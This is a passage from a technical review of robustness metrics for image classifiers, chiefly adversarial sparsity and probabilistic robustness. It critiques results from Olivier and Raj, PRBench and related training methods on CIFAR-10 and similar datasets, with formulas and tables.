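To keep PGD inside its region, the algorithm splits each new perturbation into a part along u and a part perpendicular to it. If the angle to u is larger than α, the algorithm shrinks the perpendicular part, then rescales the result to the right length. In the simpler L∞ version, PGD may change only the freed coordinates, and the binary search is over the number of freed coordinates instead of the angle.

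Binary search works because each region contains all the smaller ones around the same u. Ten halvings narrow the range to about 0.003 radians, or 3 coordinates. Each image needs 100 directions × 10 search steps × 20 PGD steps = 20,000 gradient computations. The searches for different directions can run in parallel, and Olivier and Raj report a run time of a few seconds per CIFAR-10 image for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network.

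An image's measured sparsity varies little with the choice of directions. For L2, the standard deviation over 100 directions was below 0.022, which puts the 95% margin of error for one image at about ±0.004. (The paper gives ±0.002, which is one standard error.) Sparsity varies much more between images, with a standard deviation of 0.144 in L2 and 52.8 in L∞ on the undefended ResNet-18. For an average over 1,000 images, this implies 95% margins of about ±0.009 and ±3.3. A comparison of two models on the same images can be more precise if images with high sparsity on one model also tend to have high sparsity on the other.

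PGD causes a different kind of error when it misses a successful perturbation inside the region. The search then moves on to larger regions, and the sparsity estimate comes out too high. Gradient masking can therefore inflate sparsity, just as it inflates adversarial accuracy.

### From sparsity to a number of perturbations

The title of Olivier and Raj's paper asks how many perturbations break a model, and sparsity answers that question only under strong assumptions. Suppose that k corners of the L∞ cube are successful and that they lie at random, independently of each other. A region with m free coordinates contains 2^m of the 2^n corners, so each successful corner falls outside it with probability 1 − 2^(m−n). All k fall outside with probability (1 − 2^(m−n))^k. Adding these probabilities over m gives the average number of coordinates that must be free:

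expected L∞ sparsity = Σ (1 − 2^(m−n))^k, for m from 0 to n, which is roughly n − log₂ k.

With n = 10, the sum is about 4.7 for k = 32 and 7.5 for k = 4, where the rough formula n − log₂ k gives 5 and 8. Each doubling of k, the number of successful corners, lowers the sparsity by about one coordinate. The paper proves looser bounds, with the expected value between (n − log₂ k)/4 and about (n − log₂ k) + 1.6.

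Under this formula, a sparsity of s means that about one corner in 2^s is successful. The undefended ResNet-18 has an L∞ sparsity of 56.8, so about one corner in 10^17 is successful.

That figure depends entirely on the assumption that successful corners are evenly spread. Consider three invented models with 3,072 inputs, each of which fails on exactly half of all corners:

| Corners that break the model | Share of corners | L∞ sparsity |
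|---|---|---|
| Half of the corners, chosen at random | 50% | about 1 |
| Those with more plus signs than minus signs | 50% | about 22 |
| Those with a plus sign in one particular coordinate | 50% | about 768 |

In the last case, a random corner has the right sign half of the time, and the sparsity is 0. Otherwise the attack fails until that one coordinate is free, which takes 1,536 free coordinates on average. The resulting sparsity is higher than that of any adversarially trained model in the paper, even though a random guess breaks the model half of the time.

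The second case, a linear classifier with equal weights, is closer to a real network. If its positive margin is large enough to give a sparsity of 56.8, about 18% of random corners still break it, while the even-spread formula gives one in 10^17 for the same sparsity. In a linear classifier, all the successful corners lie on the same side of a plane, so many coordinates may have to change even when successful corners are common.

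The sphere in the L2 version has infinitely many points, so k has to be the number of small failure regions of similar size. If g(α) is the share of the sphere within an angle α of a given point, the expected sparsity is the integral of (1 − g(α))^k from 0 to π. (The paper's expression for g lacks a factor of ½, so it gives a cap covering half the sphere a share of 1.) In 3,072 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle apart. It would take roughly 10^2,300 scattered regions to bring the average angle down to the 0.180 that Olivier and Raj measured on the undefended network. The failures much more likely form a few broad regions, in which case k has no clear meaning.

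Sparsity is therefore a safer measure of how far a random perturbation is from success than of how many perturbations succeed. Researchers who need the share of successful perturbations can estimate it directly, even when it is tiny. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) uses multi-level splitting, which breaks a very small probability into a product of larger ones. A probability of one in 10^17, for example, is the product of about 57 probabilities of one half. The method defines a score that reaches zero when the model fails and sets a series of levels leading up to zero. It then estimates the chance that a perturbation passes each level given that it passed the one before, using the samples that passed one level to start the next.

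Local intrinsic dimensionality also describes the space around an input. If the number of data points within a distance r of the input grows in proportion to r^d, the local dimension is d. Researchers estimate d from the distances to the input's nearest neighbours, often in the network's internal features, and Ma and colleagues used it in 2018 to detect adversarial examples. The calculation requires no attack and no limit ε, but it also doesn't involve the decision boundary, so it can't replace sparsity. A region of failures may extend in all 3,072 dimensions and still cover a tiny part of the sphere.

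### Adversarially trained models

Olivier and Raj measured sparsity on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞. They averaged it over the first 1,000 test images that each model could be made to misclassify. The table gives the results for the undefended network and seven of the adversarially trained ones, with adversarial accuracy in per cent. They measured that accuracy with only the two automatic PGD attacks from AutoAttack to save time. WideResNet-70-16 is much larger than ResNet-18.

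| Network and training method | L2 adversarial accuracy | L2 sparsity | L∞ adversarial accuracy | L∞ sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard training | 0 | 0.180 | 0 | 56.8 |
| ResNet-18, PGD training, 1 step | 62.1 | 0.559 | 40.1 | 229 |
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 67.3 | 0.553 | 47.2 | 277 |
| ResNet-18, Sehwag et al. 2021 | 73.4 | 0.539 | 52.1 | 231 |
| ResNet-18, Rade and Moosavi 2021 | 76.2 | 0.515 | 57.5 | 209 |
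| WideResNet-70-16, Gowal et al. 2020, extra data | 80.5 | 0.590 | 62.5 | 215 |
| WideResNet-70-16, Rebuffi et al. 2021, extra data | 82.3 | 0.581 | 62.9 | 213 |
| WideResNet-70-16, Rebuffi et al. 2021 | 80.4 | 0.545 | 65.8 | 202 |

Adversarial training with PGD triples the L2 sparsity of ResNet-18 and raises its L∞ sparsity almost fivefold. It therefore makes successful perturbations harder to find even on images that it doesn't fully protect.

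Among the adversarially trained models, however, sparsity doesn't rise with accuracy. The two have no clear relation in L2 and a mostly negative one in L∞, where the model with the highest accuracy (65.8%) has the lowest sparsity, and the small ResNet-18 trained with PGD has the highest sparsity but one of the lowest accuracies. Similarly, on ImageNet at an L2 limit of 1.0, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 has higher adversarial accuracy than a ResNet-18 (53.4% compared with 39.5%) but slightly lower sparsity (0.415 compared with 0.426).

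Olivier and Raj also tested a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. After ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, it had 0% adversarial accuracy and an L2 sparsity of 0.183, almost the same as the undefended ResNet-18. This is evidence against other researchers' claim that vision transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, at least for this model and norm.

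### A different set of images for each model

The negative relation in L∞ probably comes from how the average is computed. Sparsity has no natural value for an image that no allowed perturbation can break, so Olivier and Raj leave those images out. The resulting average, which they call residual sparsity, therefore covers a different set of images for each model.

Suppose an attacker can break model A on every image, and A's sparsity is 400 on the easier half of the images and 150 on the harder half. Its residual sparsity is the average, 275. Model B resists all attacks on the easier half and has a sparsity of 200 on the harder half. B is more robust on every image, but its residual sparsity is only 200 because the average excludes the images on which it resists all attacks.

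Olivier and Raj offer this explanation themselves, and one of their tests supports it. They used an image's sparsity on the undefended network to predict whether the adversarially trained network would classify it correctly. The prediction had a precision of 67% at the threshold where both kinds of error were equally common. Adversarial training therefore tends to protect images that already had high sparsity, though the prediction is far from reliable.

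The selection effect can also make a model look better than it is. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, You and Lee (2025) use sparsity to support a new loss for fast adversarial training, which creates each training perturbation with a single gradient step. The new loss is an upper bound on the usual one and penalises changes in the model's scores under attack. They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and measured L∞ sparsity at 4, 8, 12 and 16/255. They report that the new loss raised sparsity for every method at every limit, and conclude that it reduces the number of successful perturbations.

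For FGSM-CKPT, a method that varies the size of the training step, accuracy under AutoAttack rose as well, from 37.22% to 41.53% when the new loss was used throughout training. A rise in both is more convincing, because protecting more images would normally lower residual sparsity. For FGSM-RS, which starts from a random point, accuracy fell from 43.34% to 38.48%, or to 39.31% when the new loss was phased out during training. If You and Lee averaged over breakable images only, as Olivier and Raj's definition requires, the images that became breakable entered the average, probably with high sparsity. The higher sparsity of FGSM-RS may therefore result from its lower accuracy.

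Olivier and Raj mention one of several possible repairs, which is to assign every unbreakable image the maximum value, π in L2 or n in L∞. For L∞ this would give about 1,596 for PGD training and 2,012 for the larger Rebuffi model with extra data, so the better-protected model would rank first. But the maximum of 3,072 is more than ten times any measured value, so the combined number would mostly reflect adversarial accuracy. For a model with 50% adversarial accuracy, one extra point of accuracy would count as much as raising the sparsity of every breakable image by about 56.

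Another option is to average only over images that all the compared models fail on. This removes the selection effect, but it also removes the images on which the models differ most, and the result changes whenever someone adds a model to the comparison. Raising ε until every model fails on every image avoids excluding any images, but perturbations that large may change what the image shows.

A curve could include all the images by showing, for each number m, the share that stay correct when the attacker controls m randomly chosen coordinates and the others move at random. At m = 0 this share is accuracy under random corner perturbations, and at m = n it is adversarial accuracy over all corners. An unbreakable image would count as correct at every m, so it would need no invented value.

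Models trained only on clean data need almost none of these corrections. An attacker can break nearly every test image at the usual perturbation limits, so the average covers almost the same images for every model. Sparsity is therefore easiest to interpret for these models, for which adversarial accuracy is least informative. The evaluation still needs a rule for images that a model misclassifies without any attack, since almost any perturbation leaves them misclassified and their sparsity is close to zero. If the average includes them, lower clean accuracy alone will reduce a model's sparsity.

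### Sparsity at other perturbation limits

As ε grows, the adversarial accuracy of a standard ResNet-18 soon reaches zero, while its sparsity falls slowly toward zero without reaching it. Sparsity can therefore still distinguish models at limits where they all score 0%. At large L2 limits, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 has more than five times the sparsity of the standard one, although its accuracy is also near zero. The benefit of training at ε = 0.5 evidently extends well beyond that limit.

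We would expect this slow decline from a roughly linear model. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) studied attacks that may change the input only within a subspace, such as a limited set of input coordinates. It found that the success of PGD under an L∞ limit depends on ε multiplied by the share of dimensions the attacker controls, as in a simple linear model. An attacker with half the ε therefore needs twice as many coordinates for the same success rate. Sparsity is slightly different because the remaining coordinates are perturbed randomly instead of left unchanged, but in a linear model those random changes mostly cancel out. L∞ sparsity should therefore fall roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

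By the same reasoning, sparsity is closely related to the input margin. In a linear model, the sine of the L2 sparsity is about the margin divided by ε, so a sparsity of 0.180 at ε = 0.5 means a margin of about 0.09. Sparsity adds information beyond the margin only where the network is not linear. Running a minimum-norm attack on the same images would show how much of a difference in sparsity is due to a difference in margin.

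Contrary to the linear picture, the L2 sparsity of the adversarially trained network has a small local peak at ε = 0.5, the limit used in training. Over a short range, the model therefore seems to become more vulnerable as the attacker becomes weaker. L2 sparsity counts only perturbations of length exactly ε, and Olivier and Raj suggest that training removed some of length 0.5 but left shorter ones in place. The selection effect could also contribute, because as ε shrinks, more images become unbreakable and drop out of the average, leaving the most vulnerable ones.

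Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, object that sparsity describes a model at a single perturbation limit. Any one sparsity value does, though Olivier and Raj plot sparsity against ε. Guo and colleagues instead propose adversarial hypervolume, which covers a range of limits in one number. At each of ten values of ε, an attack searches for the perturbation that gives the lowest margin, meaning the model's confidence in the true class minus its confidence in the most likely wrong class. The hypervolume is approximately the area under the curve of these lowest margins, with negative margins counted as zero.

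### Preprocessing defences

Sparsity was also meant to settle the old question of whether defences that alter the image before the network classifies it block some perturbations or only mask gradients. These defences include JPEG compression, which discards fine detail; feature squeezing, which reduces the number of distinct colour values; and spatial smoothing, which replaces each pixel with a typical value from its neighbourhood. All three work against weak attacks but fail completely against strong ones, which is consistent with either explanation. Olivier and Raj argue that a defence should raise sparsity if it blocks some perturbations, but not if it only masks gradients.

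They attacked an undefended ResNet-18 with each kind of preprocessing applied to its input. Rounding in these steps blocks gradients, so they used a differentiable version of JPEG. For the other two, they used a standard approximation that ignores the preprocessing when computing gradients. Adversarial accuracy was 0% in every case.

| Preprocessing | Clean accuracy (%) | L2 sparsity | L∞ sparsity | Change in L∞ sparsity |
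|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 0.180 | 56.8 | |
| JPEG compression | 77.1 | 0.161 | 80.9 | +24.1 |
| Feature squeezing | 87.8 | 0.178 | 60.1 | +3.3 |
| Spatial smoothing | 74.0 | 0.147 | 77.7 | +20.9 |
| Feature squeezing and spatial smoothing | 74.5 | 0.174 | 86.6 | +29.8 |

The last column is calculated from the sparsities in the paper's table. The paper's text gives gains of 20.9 for JPEG and 18.7 for spatial smoothing, which don't match that table.

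None of the defences raises L2 sparsity, but JPEG and spatial smoothing both clearly raise L∞ sparsity. Feature squeezing alone adds an amount that could be due to chance, but it adds 8.9 coordinates on top of spatial smoothing, which fits its inventors' claim that the two work well together. Olivier and Raj conclude that researchers went too far in dismissing such defences as mere gradient masking. The gains are small compared with the 220 coordinates that PGD training adds, and JPEG and spatial smoothing lower clean accuracy by 11 and 14 points.

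The argument also assumes that the confined PGD attack works as well with preprocessing as without it. If the approximate gradients are less accurate, PGD will miss more perturbations and sparsity will rise even if the defence blocks nothing. L2 sparsity stayed flat, which is some evidence against this, since the same approximations would probably have raised it too. A gradient-free attack confined to the same freed coordinates would test this more directly.

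Guo and colleagues tested the same three defences on a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, and found almost the opposite pattern. Spatial smoothing raised the L2 hypervolume from 0.169 to 0.203. Every other combination of defence and norm lowered the hypervolume, and JPEG reduced the L∞ value from 0.061 to 0.0001.

This is weak evidence against the sparsity results, because hypervolume depends on how confident the model is. Preprocessing that reduces a network's confidence in its correct answers lowers the hypervolume even if failures are no easier to find. Guo and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a ResNet-18 without synthetic images. L∞ adversarial accuracy fell from 54.70% to 40.84% while hypervolume rose from 0.462 to 0.563, which they attributed to overconfidence. In their preprocessing tests, adversarial accuracy rose in every case, even where hypervolume fell. Spatial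 smoothing brought the largest gains, from 0.35% to 20.21% in L2 and from zero to 5.91% in L∞. JPEG reached 7.61% in L2 and 3.19% in L∞.

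## Probabilistic robustness: how often random perturbations cause errors

Adversarial sparsity measures how far a random perturbation is from one that succeeds. Probabilistic robustness measures how often a random perturbation succeeds by itself, without any search. For an input x with true label y, it is the probability that the model still predicts y after a random change δ from a stated distribution:

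PR(x) = P[f(x + δ) predicts y].

The failure probability is 1 − PR(x). A common distribution is uniform noise, which shifts each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image independently by a random amount between −r and r. These perturbations fill the same L∞ cube that an attacker limited to r can use. Adversarial accuracy depends on the worst point in the cube, while probabilistic robustness depends on the share of the cube that causes errors.

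The argument for this measure is that many applications have no attacker and can accept a small risk of failure. This argument is good when the changes are random, although independent noise on every pixel is a narrow model of everyday damage, since blur and fog change neighbouring pixels together. The argument is weaker when someone can keep trying. If 1% of random perturbations cause errors, an attacker who knows nothing about the model has a 95% chance of causing one within 300 attempts.

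### Two summaries of a dataset

The simplest summary is the average of PR(x) over the test inputs. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) introduces the other, ProbAcc(ρ), which is the share of inputs whose failure probability is at most ρ. For example, ProbAcc(0.01) is the share of inputs on which at most 1% of random perturbations cause an error.

Two models can have the same average accuracy under random perturbations but different ProbAcc. Suppose model C fails on 1% of the perturbations around every image, while model D always fails on 1% of the images and never on the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 99%. ProbAcc(0.01) is 100% for C and 99% for D, but ProbAcc(0.005) is 0% for C and still 99% for D. The average doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated on a few images, and ProbAcc depends on a threshold, much as adversarial accuracy depends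 on ε.

With uniform noise, ProbAcc(0) is practically the same as adversarial accuracy, because an input passes only if failures take up none of the cube's volume. Lowering ρ to 0 therefore moves the metric gradually from random to worst-case robustness in principle, but nearly all of the difference between the two appears at values of ρ too small to measure by sampling.

### Estimating a small probability

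To estimate PR(x), a researcher draws N random perturbations, runs the model on each perturbed input and records the share of correct predictions. This requires no gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate the result. The estimate is also unbiased, whereas an attack that misses a successful perturbation always overstates the model's robustness.

Rare failures are hard to measure by random sampling. If the failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N samples is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives N ≈ 3/p. A researcher therefore needs about 300 samples with no failures to conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, and about 3 million to conclude that it is below one in a million. For probabilities as small as one in 10^17, only an indirect method such as multi-level splitting is practical.

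PRBench, the benchmark by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, uses 100 samples per image, which is too few to classify individual images reliably at ρ = 0.01. An image passes if at most one of its 100 samples causes an error. An image with a true failure probability of 2% therefore wrongly passes 40% of the time, and one with a failure probability of 0.5% wrongly fails 9% of the time.

The dataset average is much more precise because it pools about a million samples. Most of its uncertainty comes from the choice of test images. For an average of 97.64% over roughly 9,500 images, the 95% margin of error is at most about 0.3 percentage points.

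### Why random noise does so much less damage than an attack

For a linear classifier, only the part of a perturbation that points straight towards the decision boundary affects the output. An attacker puts the whole perturbation in that direction. Random noise is spread over all d dimensions, so noise of length L typically has a component of only L/√d in any given direction, and it needs a length of about m√d to reach a boundary at distance m.

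In CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. If the L2 margin is 0.25, an attack of length 0.25 can reach the boundary, while random noise needs a length of about 14 for its typical component towards the boundary to reach 0.25. Noise that long shifts each colour value by about 64 of the 255 steps, which makes the picture visibly grainy. An attack of length 0.25, spread evenly, would shift each value by about one step.

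At a length of 14, only about 16% of random perturbations cross the boundary, and half point away from it. Perturbations need a length of about 6, or 24 times the margin, to cause errors 1% of the time.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved bounds on this ratio for linear classifiers. They define robustness to random noise as the greatest length at which a random perturbation changes the prediction with probability at most ρ. They show that this length, divided by the margin, is

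at least √(d / (2 ln(2/ρ))) and at most 1 / √(1 − (12ρ)^(1/d)),

for any ρ below 1/12. Both bounds grow in proportion to √d when d is large. With d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.01, they are about 17 and 38, on either side of the estimate of 24.

Fawzi and colleagues also measured the gap on real images, using classifiers that tell handwritten fours from fives in MNIST. They scaled each image to a length of 1. For a linear support vector machine, the smallest adversarial perturbation had an average length of 0.08, while random noise reached a 1% failure rate at a length of 0.97. The ratio of 12 matches the calculation above for MNIST's 784 pixels. Two classifiers with curved boundaries, based on second- and third-degree polynomials, were more robust to both kinds of perturbation, but the ratio stayed between 10 and 12.

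### What PRBench measured

PRBench covers 229 models, spanning 13 training methods, seven image datasets and ten architectures. For each model, it reports clean accuracy, accuracy under four attacks, both summaries of probabilistic robustness and training time, and it combines its measures into a composite score. On every dataset except MNIST, the adversarial training methods limit perturbations to an L∞ radius of 8/255. The tests use random noise at that radius, which the tables round to 0.03, and at 0.08, 0.1 and 0.12. Noise at the largest radius shifts a colour value by up to 31 steps.

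The next table gives results, in percent, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise. Noise training uses the same distribution as the test noise at 0.03.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Average PR, r = 0.03 | Average PR, r = 0.08 | Average PR, r = 0.12 | ProbAcc(0.01), r = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.85 | 0.00 | 97.64 | 76.19 | 47.07 | 89.82 |
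| Uniform-noise training | 94.17 | 0.00 | 99.12 | 90.92 | 70.48 | 94.90 |
| PGD training | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 97.89 | 94.85 | 98.01 |
| TRADES | 83.34 | 48.99 | 99.55 | 97.74 | 94.55 | 98.22 |

Standard and noise training both have zero adversarial accuracy, but noise training has 23 points higher probabilistic robustness at a radius of 0.12. Probabilistic robustness therefore avoids the floor effect for models trained on clean data. At a radius of 0.03 it has a ceiling effect instead, since every score is close to 100%. The gap of 0.08 points between PGD training and TRADES is small enough to be chance.

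The ProbAcc column shows that the regions of failure are small. For about 90% of the images that the standard network classifies correctly, at most one in 100 random perturbations causes an error, yet AutoAttack finds a successful perturbation for all of them. The remaining tenth of the images account for at least three-fifths of all the errors that noise causes at this radius.

At larger radii, the linear approximation underestimates the error rate. The sparsity of an undefended ResNet-18 implied a typical L2 margin of about 0.09. Uniform noise with a radius of 0.12 has a typical component of 0.07 in any one direction, so it should cross a flat boundary at that distance about 10% of the time. The standard network in the table fails 53% of the time. The two networks differ, and each image has nine possible wrong classes, but the gap is so large that the network's scores probably respond to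 strong noise in ways that the gradient at the clean image doesn't predict.

The kind of noise matters as much as its radius. At 0.12, the standard network scores 47.07% under uniform noise, 30.60% under Gaussian noise and 29.79% under Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise. PRBench kept all three within the same radius. If it did so by clipping, many Gaussian and Laplace values would be exactly at the limit, and the typical perturbation would be larger than under uniform noise.

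That would also explain an odd result for noise training. A network trained on Gaussian noise scores 85.32% under uniform noise at 0.12, while one trained on uniform noise scores 70.48%. PGD training scores higher than both, and its score changes little with the kind of noise, from 94.85% under uniform noise to 91.29% under Laplace noise.

### Which inputs the average should include

These scores count only the images that each model classifies correctly without noise. The PGD-trained model misclassifies 16% of the test images even without noise, and those images don't affect its score of 99.63%.

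Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images, averaged over the noise, that the model classifies correctly both with and without noise. At a radius of 0.03, this share is 92.6% for standard training, 93.3% for noise training and 83.5% for PGD training. PGD training therefore ranks last on this measure, although it ranks first on the score alone. At a radius of 0.12, the share is 44.6% for standard training, 66.4% for noise training and 79.5% for PGD training.

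The product counts an image as a failure if the model misclassifies it without noise, even if noise corrects the mistake. Counting these corrections as successes is very unlikely to change the ranking at 0.03, because noise would have to correct more than half of the PGD network's mistakes to close the gap with standard training.

The same calculation gives varied results elsewhere in the benchmark, as the following table shows for five combinations of dataset and network. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but more varied images, ImageNet-50 is a 50-class subset of ImageNet, and ViT-Large is a pretrained vision transformer. Each cell gives the result as a percentage of all test images, first at a radius of 0.03 and then at 0.12.

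| Dataset and network | Standard training | Uniform-noise training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.6 / 44.6 | 93.3 / 66.4 | 83.5 / 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Large | 97.8 / 86.7 | 97.5 / 89.1 | 87.0 / 85.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 64.6 / 16.9 | 72.7 / 30.4 | 57.6 / 51.7 |
| CINIC-10, ResNet-18 | 58.1 / 1.1 | 83.7 / 18.0 | 67.9 / 60.8 |
| ImageNet-50, ResNet-18 | 79.1 / 69.9 | 78.7 / 70.3 | 63.2 / 58.8 |

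At a radius of 0.03, noise training beats PGD training in every row, but standard training does worse than PGD training on CINIC-10, even after the correction. At 0.12, PGD training is clearly the best method with the small network on small images, but the worst with the transformer and on ImageNet-50.

PRBench deliberately leaves out misclassified images when computing ProbAcc. Code released by Robey and colleagues included them, which PRBench treats as an inconsistency to correct, on the grounds that a model that keeps a wrong answer under noise is "robustly wrong" and deserves no credit for it.

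That would be a problem if the metric compared each prediction with the model's own prediction on the clean image. But PR(x) compares it with the true label, so an image that stays misclassified already scores zero, and including it gives no model credit. The team also quotes another paper's rule that the robustness of a misclassified input "should be 0". That rule is a reason to count such inputs as failures, which is different from dropping them.

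A better argument for leaving out inputs the model already gets wrong is that doing so separates two properties. Clean accuracy measures how often the model is right, and the conditional score measures how easily noise turns a right answer into a wrong one. Leaving those inputs out loses no information as long as both numbers are reported.

Ranking models by the conditional score alone can mislead because each model's average covers a different set of images. The same selection effect distorts sparsity. Among the WideResNet-28-10 models trained on CIFAR-100, the highest conditional score at 0.12 is 93.09%, for adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images. This model also has the lowest clean accuracy, 42.01%. Over all images it scores 39.1%, compared with 56.4% for TRADES.

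PRBench doesn't seem to exclude misclassified images throughout. It lists a generalisation gap for each model, which is the score on the training set minus the score on the test set. For PGD training, the listed gap at 0.03 is 11.4 points, but a test score of 99.63% allows a gap of at most 0.37 points. The listed gap is possible only if its calculation includes misclassified images, as adversarial accuracy in the neighbouring columns does.

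For ranking models, the share of all images is the safer choice, reported alongside clean accuracy. To isolate the effect of noise, a researcher could instead average over the images that every compared model classifies correctly.

### Training for probabilistic robustness

Noise training is the simplest way to train for this metric, because it lowers the average loss under the same kind of noise that the test uses. Its weakness is that most random perturbations are harmless, so the few that cause errors have little influence on the average.

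Robey and colleagues proposed to train on the worst of the random perturbations. Their objective is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, which here is the average loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations:

CVaR = the minimum over α of α + E[max(loss − α, 0)] / ρ.

At the minimum, α is the loss that a share ρ of the perturbations exceed. Only those perturbations contribute to the second term, so the model learns only from them. With ρ = 1 the objective is ordinary noise training, and as ρ approaches 0 it approaches the worst-case objective of adversarial training. In practice the method samples a limited number of perturbations for each image (20 in PRBench), so with ρ = 0.1 the model would learn mainly from the worst two.

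This approach has strong theoretical support. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes the same work, reports that in high-dimensional settings a classifier robust to most perturbations can match the clean accuracy of the best possible classifier, while one robust to all of them may not. Learning a classifier that is robust to most perturbations also takes no more data than standard training, whereas adversarial learning can require arbitrarily more. The √d gap makes the first result plausible, because random noise moves an image so little towards the boundary that a classifier can resist most of it without losing accuracy.

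AT-PR, a method from 2025, starts from adversarial training instead. For each image, it runs PGD from several starting points to collect adversarial examples, then follows the gradient from each one to the nearest decision boundary and measures the distance. It trains on the example with the greatest distance, which lies inside the widest region of failures it has found. Correcting a wide region should remove more of the failure probability than correcting a narrow one.

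The next table compares these methods for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. PRBench added the KL-PGD variant, which looks for the perturbation that changes the predicted probabilities most, as TRADES does, and then trains on the result with the ordinary loss. Each "all images" figure is the corresponding figure multiplied by clean accuracy. Training time is in seconds per pass through the training set, and all other figures are percentages.

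| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Average PR, r = 0.12 | All images, r = 0.03 | All images, r = 0.12 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.00 | 70.48 | 93.3 | 66.4 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 0.00 | 68.27 | 88.7 | 61.4 | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 95.46 | 86.1 | 82.4 | 160 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 94.85 | 83.5 | 79.5 | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 44.77 | 94.72 | 87.2 | 82.9 | 27 |

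CVaR does no better than plain noise training on any measure here and takes 20 times as long. It also takes twice as long as PGD training, although Robey and colleagues describe their method as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training. The amount of computation depends heavily on the number of samples per image, so both findings may be true in their own settings.

The CVaR network also shows signs of gradient masking. It keeps 33.45% accuracy under 20-step PGD, but both AutoAttack and an attack by Carlini and Wagner reduce it to zero.

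AT-PR improves on PGD training on every measure except AutoAttack accuracy and training time. KL-PGD achieves about the same results in a sixth of the time, even though it isn't designed for probabilistic robustness. This makes it doubtful that searching for the widest region of failures is worth the extra time.

### Sampling harmful perturbations

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive their method from a lower bound on PR(x). They state the bound in terms of the divergence between two distributions, but it reduces to a simple argument. When a model misclassifies an image, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The average loss over random perturbations is therefore at least 0.69 times the failure probability, which gives

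PR(x) ≥ 1 − (average loss under noise) / 0.69.

If the average loss is 0.07, for example, at most about 10% of the perturbations can cause an error. Noise training lowers the average loss, which reduces this maximum.

Their algorithm starts from a random image and takes 100 gradient steps that raise the loss and keep the result close to the original image, with a little random noise at each step. This procedure, called Langevin dynamics, produces a random sample of harmful perturbations instead of the single worst one. The algorithm then trains on these samples, weighting each in proportion to exp(−β × loss), so those with a higher loss count less.

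In the derivation, the weights exactly cancel the preference for harmful perturbations, so the training step matches noise training on average. This requires β = 0.42 and several perturbations of the same image. To save time, the algorithm uses one perturbation per image and compares weights across different images. With β = 0.42, the hardest images would then get almost no weight, so Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir set β to 0.001. At that value, two images whose losses differ by 10 have weights that differ by only 1%. In practice, the method is close to unweighted training on the harmful samples, and the bound does little to justify it.

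They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100 random perturbations per image. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are typical. All figures are percentages, and the noise scales aren't directly comparable to the radii in PRBench.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Average PR, scale 0.1 | Average PR, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.75 | 0.00 | 49.82 | 16.36 |
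| PGD training | 82.00 | 45.80 | 95.26 | 77.03 |
| AT-PR | 80.33 | 40.58 | 95.25 | 78.22 |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 82.44 | 32.53 | 95.53 | 80.62 |

Compared with PGD training, the new method gains 3.6 points under the strongest noise and loses 13.3 points under attack. The true loss may be different, since the tests didn't include AutoAttack. The robustness scores exceed clean accuracy, so they must leave out misclassified images too. This has little effect on the comparison because the two methods have nearly equal clean accuracy.

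Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir attribute much of the gain to the weights. Without them, the score at scale 0.2 falls from 67.12% to 63.98% for a large network on CIFAR-100. But for ResNet-18 on the same dataset, it is 59.83% without the weights and 59.78% with them. A difference of about 1% in the weights is unlikely to cause a three-point gain, which could come from ordinary variation between training runs. The comparison also leaves out noise training, the method that the bound supports most directly.

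### Is probabilistic robustness free with adversarial training?

PRBench concludes that adversarial training provides probabilistic robustness "for free", but that the reverse isn't true. It suggests, as a deliberately bold hypothesis, that there may be little practical need for separate methods that target probabilistic robustness. It limits this hypothesis to its own evaluation setting and says that such methods are not obsolete.

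The benchmark supports the second half of the conclusion well. Across it, models trained with noise or CVaR have accuracy at or near zero under AutoAttack, even where their probabilistic robustness is above 99%. The √d gap explains why, since training can remove most of the failures caused by random noise and still leave many that an attack can find.

Adversarial training gives probabilistic robustness "for free" only to someone who has already decided to use it. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, PGD training takes ten times as long as standard training and lowers clean accuracy by 11 points. If the only goal is to classify images correctly under mild random noise, noise training gives better results over all images and takes no longer than standard training.

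Under stronger noise, how noise training compares with PGD training depends on the noise used in training. The CIFAR-10 network trained on Gaussian noise has a clean accuracy of 93.32%. Under uniform test noise at a radius of 0.12, it scores 85.32% on the images it classifies correctly without noise. That is 79.6% of all images, practically the same as the 79.5% for PGD training. Under Gaussian test noise at that radius, PGD training scores higher, with 76.7% against 65.8%. On CINIC-10, it scores higher even under uniform noise, with 60.8% against 44.0%.

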